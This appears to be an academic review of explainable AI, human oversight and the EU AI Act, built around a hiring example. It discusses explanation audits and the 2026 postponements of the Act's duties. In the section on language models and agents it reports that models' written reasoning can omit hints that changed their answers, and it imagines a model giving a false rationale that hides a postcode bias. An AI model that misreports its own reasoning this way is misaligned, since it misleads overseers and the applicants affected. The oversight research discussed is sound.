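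In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) give human oversight as an example of a desideratum whose substantial satisfaction requires understanding, because oversight consists partly in people noticing that something is wrong. If nobody understands the system well enough to notice, there is no oversight, even if someone has been appointed to oversee it. A hiring system, by contrast, can be fair even if nobody understands it, and understanding then only lets people know that it is fair.

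They describe understanding through six groups of abilities. Most of their examples concern applicants, auditors and developers, but the scheme also fits the hiring manager.

| Ability | What it involves | For the hiring manager |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Grasping what a piece of information means | He knows that the 10 beside April's name is her rank |
| Assessing | Judging whether an output is inadequate | He notices that her rank depends on something irrelevant |
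| Predicting | Anticipating what the system will do | He expects it to underrate people with career breaks and reads their applications himself |
| Intervening | Changing the input or the system to reach a goal | He corrects a wrong date in her file and has the system rank her again |
| Explaining | Giving the causes of an output or describing how the system works | He tells April why she did not get an interview |
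| Designing | Specifying a system's components and how they work together | He can leave this to the developers |

The abilities lower in the table tend to be more demanding, but Speith and colleagues advise against always aiming for them. Recognizing is enough to follow the ranking. To oversee the ranking, the manager must at least be able to assess it, and predicting helps him decide where to look. Sometimes background knowledge is enough for anyone to see that a system is wrong, as when it labels a person a gorilla.

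Researchers can test these abilities, for example by asking people to choose between equally accurate systems that rely on different features. Someone might pass by guessing or by repeating a memorised explanation, so Speith and colleagues suggest asking for the explanation in other words or for predictions about many new cases. The philosopher Maya Krishnan would skip understanding and work directly on goals such as fairness. Speith and colleagues reply that similar gaps in understanding hinder many goals, and that naming the missing ability shows what an explanation has to achieve. This reply is especially strong for oversight, because understanding is part of that goal.

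### What explanations cannot supply

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. Speith did not work on this paper, but Baum and Langer did. It holds that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- She has causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
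- She has epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what would prevent it.
- She has self-control, meaning that she can decide on any available course of action and carry it out.
- She has fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do the job properly.

An overseer who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight. They connect the system's understandability only with epistemic access, which also depends on factors such as training, expertise and time.

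A perfectly explained ranking would therefore not help Herbert if his company ignored his objections, or if he were too tired to concentrate. His intentions may also conflict, since he must both find the best candidates for the company and prevent unfairness. If he has to file a report each time he overrules the system, he may stop overruling it.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested the effect of limiting people's options by having 274 participants monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. An AI system left each participant with all six possible actions, or only four, two or one, and in the final situation every action led to a crash. Participants with one option felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The single option also produced the best decisions in the earlier situations,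 so the safest design left people feeling least responsible. These results concern how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were, but they fit the view that a person needs a real choice as well as information.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Herbert made up his mind about April before he saw the ranking. A manager who sees the ranking first may never disagree with it because, as Sterz and colleagues note, people who have seen a system's output pay more attention to evidence that agrees with it. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) reviews experiments on how people use such recommendations.

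In one study, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and they spent less time and made fewer clicks. By contrast, Schemmer and colleagues found that people relied too little on AI when judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The AI was right 86% of the time, but participants kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. They scored 53.9% with its help and 55.5% without it.

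Buijsman cites several studies in which explanations that listed important factors or counterfactuals brought little or no improvement in reliance or performance. Participants in such studies were also no better at predicting the system's outputs, so he concludes that they had not understood it and that the studies provide little evidence about what real understanding would do. That is a fair reading, but it could be used to dismiss any negative result about explanations unless researchers also tested explanations that people demonstrably understood.

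Some results are more encouraging. In two studies Buijsman cites, from 2023 and 2025, explanations designed to make the output easier to check reduced over-reliance and improved performance. Spatola gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that offered either answers alone or answers with explanations. When the chatbot began to make more mistakes, people who saw only answers kept relying on it as before. Those who saw explanations had relied on it less from the start, so part of the benefit may have been general caution.

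These experiments support giving Herbert something he can check, but they don't show that explanations make people more responsible. Faas and colleagues measured felt responsibility but varied the options, not the explanations.

### Explaining decisions instead of systems

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that we should demand explanations for decisions, not for the systems that make them. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she started dancing. By the same standard, software that detects cardiac arrest in emergency calls needs no explanation. It recognised 93% of cases, against 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins thinks it cannot do harm, since the operator would be no better off without it. But he admits in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless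 the software reports one, which is the kind of over-reliance that Dell'Acqua observed.

Baum and colleagues can accept most of this, because they ask for explanations only where a decision can do serious moral harm. Robbins agrees with them that the explanation should go to the person using the system, so she can accept or overrule the output.

Robbins's other argument is harder to accommodate. He says an explanation helps Herbert only if Herbert knows which considerations are acceptable, and in that case the company could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. Robbins underestimates how much easier it is to recognise a bad consideration than to list all the good ones with their weights. Herbert can see that a postcode is irrelevant without being able to write a formula for a good manager. Robbins allows that a system may discover new considerations, but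 thinks people should then test them and write them into a program too. That would be sensible for a pattern that holds generally, but many considerations matter only in combination with others.

Buijsman reaches the more practical conclusion that people must be able to explain the final decision but not necessarily the system. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score highly and sends the rest to employees, who judge them without AI help, so every rejection comes from a person who can explain it. This is an alternative to the argument of Baum and colleagues because it ensures that a person is responsible without anyone having to explain the system. The approach would be harder to use in hiring, because each automatic invitation takes one of a few interview places, whereas an insurer can pay one claim without rejecting another.

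### Whether AI systems have reasons

Reason explanations seem to presuppose that AI systems have reasons. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations an agent acts on. Someone who eats spinach because she wrongly believes it is a good source of iron has a motivating reason that is false. Baum and colleagues want explanations to give motivating reasons, because a system can also be wrong. They count information as a system's reason if it plays the right role in determining the output, and they do not claim that the system is aware of its reasons.

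They admit that an opaque system may contain no reasoning process, or one that people cannot access or understand. They reply that the reasons people give for their own decisions also simplify what happens in the brain, and that researchers could build a simpler model that behaves like the system in similar cases and take the reasons from that model. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes the idea that human and AI decisions are equally opaque, pointing to at least one relevant difference. A manager who says he rejected April for lack of experience is under some pressure to treat the next applicant the same way, but a simplified model puts no such pressure on the system it describes.

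Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, criticises the idea more directly. He argues that if reasons are causal states or dispositions, it is unclear how an opaque model's states could amount to taking something to count in favour of an output. If reasons are a matter of interpretation, an explanation must show how the decision looks good from the decision-maker's point of view, which assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff thinks that opaque models do not meet this condition, and that talking about their reasons may lead people to rely on the models too much.

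*The Reasons of AI Systems*, which Speith co-wrote with Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, defends talk of AI systems having reasons. It starts from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well. The 2022 paper suggests how this premise might support the conclusion, since a system that works well in many situations must be responding to facts that really favour its recommendations. This makes it reasonable to call those facts the system's reasons in the functional sense, but there is still a danger that Herbert will take the word to mean more than that.

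The dispute may matter less to the argument about responsibility than it seems. Herbert needs to know which considerations shaped the recommendation and whether each one counted against April or only cancelled something in her favour. A causal explanation that told him this would do just as well. Extracting this information is the harder problem. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, propose a way to calculate how strongly a part of a neural network supports a proposition, such as that an image shows the digit 2. Their method is still far from showing that a bribe cancels the value of a degree.

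### Language models and agents

Baum and colleagues wrote about decision-support systems, which make recommendations but leave the decision to a person. A language model can also write a paragraph of reasons for rejecting April and answer Herbert's questions about it. Marchettoni (2025) argues in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* that an AI system that can give and ask for reasons can count as a participant in reasoning. But Baum and colleagues also require that a reason explanation contain only information that contributed to the output. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's account of its own output isn't really an explanation, because it is newly generated text and not an accurate report of how the output came about.

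The same doubt applies to the reasoning that many newer models write out before they answer. Researchers can test this reasoning by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer but does not appear in the reasoning, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. Models have failed such tests, so Herbert cannot treat written reasoning as a complete record.

Suppose a model writes that April lacks leadership experience, when in fact her postcode lowered her rank. Herbert checks her file, finds that she does lack such experience, and rejects her. Someone with the same record and a different postcode would have got an interview, but Herbert has no way to know that. He is worse off than if the model had given only a recommendation, because he now thinks he knows why it ranked her low. He can still treat the explanation as an argument about April and check its claims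 against her file. To find the bias, someone would have to compare the model's rankings of many similar applicants.

AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, raise a further difficulty because there may be no recommendation for a person to accept or reject. Baum and colleagues think their argument applies, with changes, to many cases where a person supervises a system and can step in. An agent that screens applicants, writes to them and fills the interview places might take hundreds of steps before Herbert looks. The argument carries over best if the agent stops before the steps that matter, such as sending rejections, and gives him accurate reasons and enough time to check them. If nobody reviews a step, only the people who deployed or built the agent are left to blame, and they may not have been able to foresee what it would do.

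## What the arguments mean for the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and legally requires some of what Speith and his co-authors ask for. It sorts AI systems by risk and places most of its demands on high-risk systems, including those used in hiring. In Speith and Steffen's interview, Speith calls the Act promising because it aims to be broad enough to cope with rapid changes in AI. But he distinguishes law from ethics. The Act attaches duties to levels of risk, whereas an ethical judgement may require looking at each system and use individually.

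The breadth Speith welcomes also leaves the draft Act's call for "sufficient understanding" of AI systems unclear. In their paper on abilities, he and his colleagues object that how much understanding is sufficient depends on who wants to understand, which aspect of the system, and for what purpose.

A broad law can still work if someone settles these details for each kind of system. *Explainability and Transparency in Practice* (Speith and Xu, 2024) compares corporate and national AI ethics guidelines from Germany and China. Audits can go into more detail because they deal with one system at a time.

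### Auditing explanations

Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems*, with Speith among the six authors, propose that auditors examine whether a system's explanations are good enough, and that a certificate could tell others the result. They think no single discipline can judge this, so their audit has four parts:

- The technical part asks whether the system offers explanations at all, whether these describe its workings truthfully, whether they adapt to different people, and whether the developers can justify any trade-off between accuracy and explainability.
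- The psychological part asks whether people understand the system better, whether the information suits their task, whether they can get at it easily, and whether it informs them or merely nudges them.
- The legal part asks whether the system complies with data protection law and, once in force, the AI Act.
- The ethical part asks whether the user can decide responsibly, whether anyone could detect discrimination, and whether affected people can contest a decision.

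The proposal is so far a set of questions with no thresholds for passing, and it leaves concrete auditing processes to future work.

### Who owes an explanation to whom

The Act assigns its duties mainly to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. In the hiring example, the provider is a software firm and the deployer is the company with the vacancy. Three of its articles deal most directly with explanation.

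Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must also come with instructions that are correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers (activeMind.legal, *Article 13*).

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret outputs correctly, override them and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the article in full.

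Article 86 gives an affected person the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The decision must affect her significantly, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission's first draft contained no such individual rights (AlgoSoc, *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation*, 2024).

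| Article | Who owes what | To whom | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The software firm owes an interpretable system and clear instructions | The company | Applicants, and the manager unless the company passes the information on |
| 14 | The software firm owes a system that people can oversee | The company, for the benefit of its hiring manager | Applicants, who benefit only if the manager does his job well |
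| 86 | The company owes an explanation of the decision and the system's part in it | The rejected applicant | Applicants as a group |

The adopted Article 14 partly addresses the objection to "sufficient understanding". It specifies who must understand (the overseers), what they must understand (the system's capacities and limitations) and why (to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights), but not how much understanding is enough. Its purpose also differs from that of Baum and colleagues, who want someone to be responsible for a harmful decision. A manager who reliably catches errors serves the purpose of Article 14 even if it would not be fitting to blame him for those he misses.

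Article 86 fills a gap that Langer, Baum and colleagues noticed in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. In their auditing paper, they read that law's special rules on automated decisions as not applying if a human checks the decision. Article 86 covers decisions that a company takes "on the basis of the output", so it applies even when a manager makes the final choice.

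Article 86 requires less than Speith and his co-authors would like. A company might tell an applicant that software ranked all candidates and that a manager read the top twenty applications and preferred people with more experience. This covers the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but it does not tell her that an eighteen-month gap in her CV put her in 90th place. The article's recital, reproduced by Springlex, supports a stricter reading. It says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and the applicant can hardly contest her ranking without knowing what lowered it.

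### When the duties apply

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Annex III includes hiring, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. The stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

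The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that the remaining provisions apply from 2 August 2026 unless the Omnibus postponed them. On paper, applicants gained a right to an explanation sixteen months before software firms must supply the information that companies need to give one. The company's duty under Article 26 to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system also starts in December 2027, so until then an applicant may not know that there is anything to ask about.

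Even the right to an explanation in Article 86 may be weaker than it looks. It covers high-risk systems, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, so a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, it exempts the companies using those systems from everything in the Act except its prohibitions, including from Article 86. A court might read both the postponement and the exemption more narrowly. The exemption also covers further copies of an unchanged system, so a private company could install an old hiring system in 2029 without having to comply with the human oversight requirements in Article 14.

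The Omnibus also weakened the general duty in Article 4, which had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support this knowledge, but need not guarantee "any specific level" of it in any individual. The European Union justifies the change by pointing to the burden on smaller firms. The change makes the more specific wording of Article 14, which the Omnibus did not amend, more important for anyone who wants overseers to understand their systems.

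### Turning "understand" into a test

Speith and colleagues' groups of abilities offer a way to make Article 14's requirements testable, since most of them correspond to a task that a tester could give a hiring manager.

| Demand in Article 14 | Ability | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the output correctly | Recognizing | He says what a rank of 90 means and what it does not mean |
| Understand capacities and limitations | Predicting | He picks out, before seeing the ranking, the applicants whom the system will underrate |
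| Notice anomalies | Assessing | He reviews rankings in which testers have planted faults |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Assessing | Testers compare how often he follows right and wrong rankings |
| Override or stop the system | Intervening | He halts a faulty run before rejections go out |

Article 86 adds the ability to explain, because someone at the company must be able to tell an applicant how the decision came about.

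Passing these tests would not be enough if the company ignored the manager's objections. Sterz and colleagues link the power to override and stop a system to two of their conditions for effective oversight, causal power and self-control. They also point to Article 26, which requires the deployer to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article ensures that the manager meets their remaining condition, fitting intentions.

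The test for automation bias goes beyond the wording of Article 14, which requires only awareness. A manager can know about automation bias and still follow a wrong ranking. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should require awareness instead of regulating the risk directly. They also criticise the Act's focus on providers, since the bias depends partly on the context in which people work. A software firm cannot stop a company from giving its manager three hundred applications to review in an afternoon. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to draw on research into automation bias and to hold both providers and deployers accountable.

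### Checklists and experiments

Article 14 does not prescribe an explanation method or a test of understanding. Langer, Lazar and Baum, all of whom have written with Speith, expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had training and a warning about trusting outputs too much, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor can check these items in an hour, but an overseer whopasses could still miss eight of ten planted faults.

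An experiment would reveal this. Suppose a manager passes if he catches at least 8 of 10 planted faults. Someone who generally catches only 60% of faults would still pass about one time in six. With 50 faults and a pass mark of 40, he would pass less than 1% of the time, but somebody would have to prepare 50 realistic faulty rankings and pay him to review them. The test must also include sound rankings, because otherwise a manager could pass by rejecting everything.

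Langer, Lazar and Baum add that results from one setting may not carry over to another. Overseeing a self-driving car takes sustained attention, while overseeing a hiring system may take training in moral reasoning. It is also unclear whether testers should repeat an experiment whenever the software or the staff changes. Fairness is another problem, because testers must decide which standard of fairness applies before they can plant an unfair ranking.

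They propose combining the two approaches, for example by adding an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That would miss a manager who passes the checklist easily but overlooks most faults. It might be better for the software firm to run one large experiment with typical hiring managers, and for each company to run a short check with its own staff after major updates. The large experiment would show whether the explanations help at all, and the short check would at least identify a manager who notices almost nothing.

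Doing nothing until standards arrive is also risky. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choice afterwards as the best available. In *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) report similar worries among eight experts in law, compliance and AI, interviewed between December 2024 and March 2025. Several complained that the Act does not define what counts as transparent or interpretable, and some feared that companies would adopt superficial explanations just to comply. They also said that common explanation tools are too technical for most users, that few companies have the skills to use them well, and that more interpretable systems are often less accurate.

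The experts agreed with Speith that different people need different explanations. They asked for clearer standards, rules for particular sectors and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI systems under an authority's supervision. The Omnibus now gives each member state until 2 August 2027 to have at least one sandbox running. Eight people are too few to show how common these views are, especially since Dhaini and colleagues contacted fifty. Most of the eight also worked for consultancies or technology companies, which have an interest in knowing exactly what they must do.

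### Duties that explanations do not cover

Better explanations would meet only some of the Act's requirements. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that predicts how much longer patients will need intensive care, so that doctors can decide whom to move when the ward is full. A heat map shows doctors the five factors that most influenced each prediction.

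Hummel and colleagues argue that explanations such as heat maps can help a provider meet its duties to manage risks, make the system transparent and enable oversight. The provider must also look after data quality, record keeping, cybersecurity and quality management, where a heat map is of little use. An explanation also does not establish that a prediction is right. They report no test of whether doctors who see the heat map catch more wrong predictions, so their claim about oversight is still a hypothesis.

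Hummel and colleagues also compare the Act's roles with the five stakeholder classes of the 2021 model. Developers and deployers have clear counterparts in the Act, but users and affected parties appear only under scattered terms such as "natural persons". The Act leaves the needs of these two groups largely to providers and deployers, with Article 86 as a partial exception. Hummel and colleagues conclude that XAI researchers should speak up for both groups. Their own project had a similar gap, since its requirements workshop included doctors and machine-learning researchers but no patients.

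The regulator's role is less clear-cut than in the 2021 model. The Act divides it among several bodies, and Hummel and colleagues observe that the developer also takes on part of it when the provider assesses its own system. Providers of hiring software do assess their own systems, because biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that may need an outside assessor. The firm that sells the ranking system will therefore decide, at least at first, whether a hiring manager can understand it well enough. An independent audit like the one Speith and his co-authors proposed in 2021 would check that judgement, but the firm would have to commission it voluntarily.
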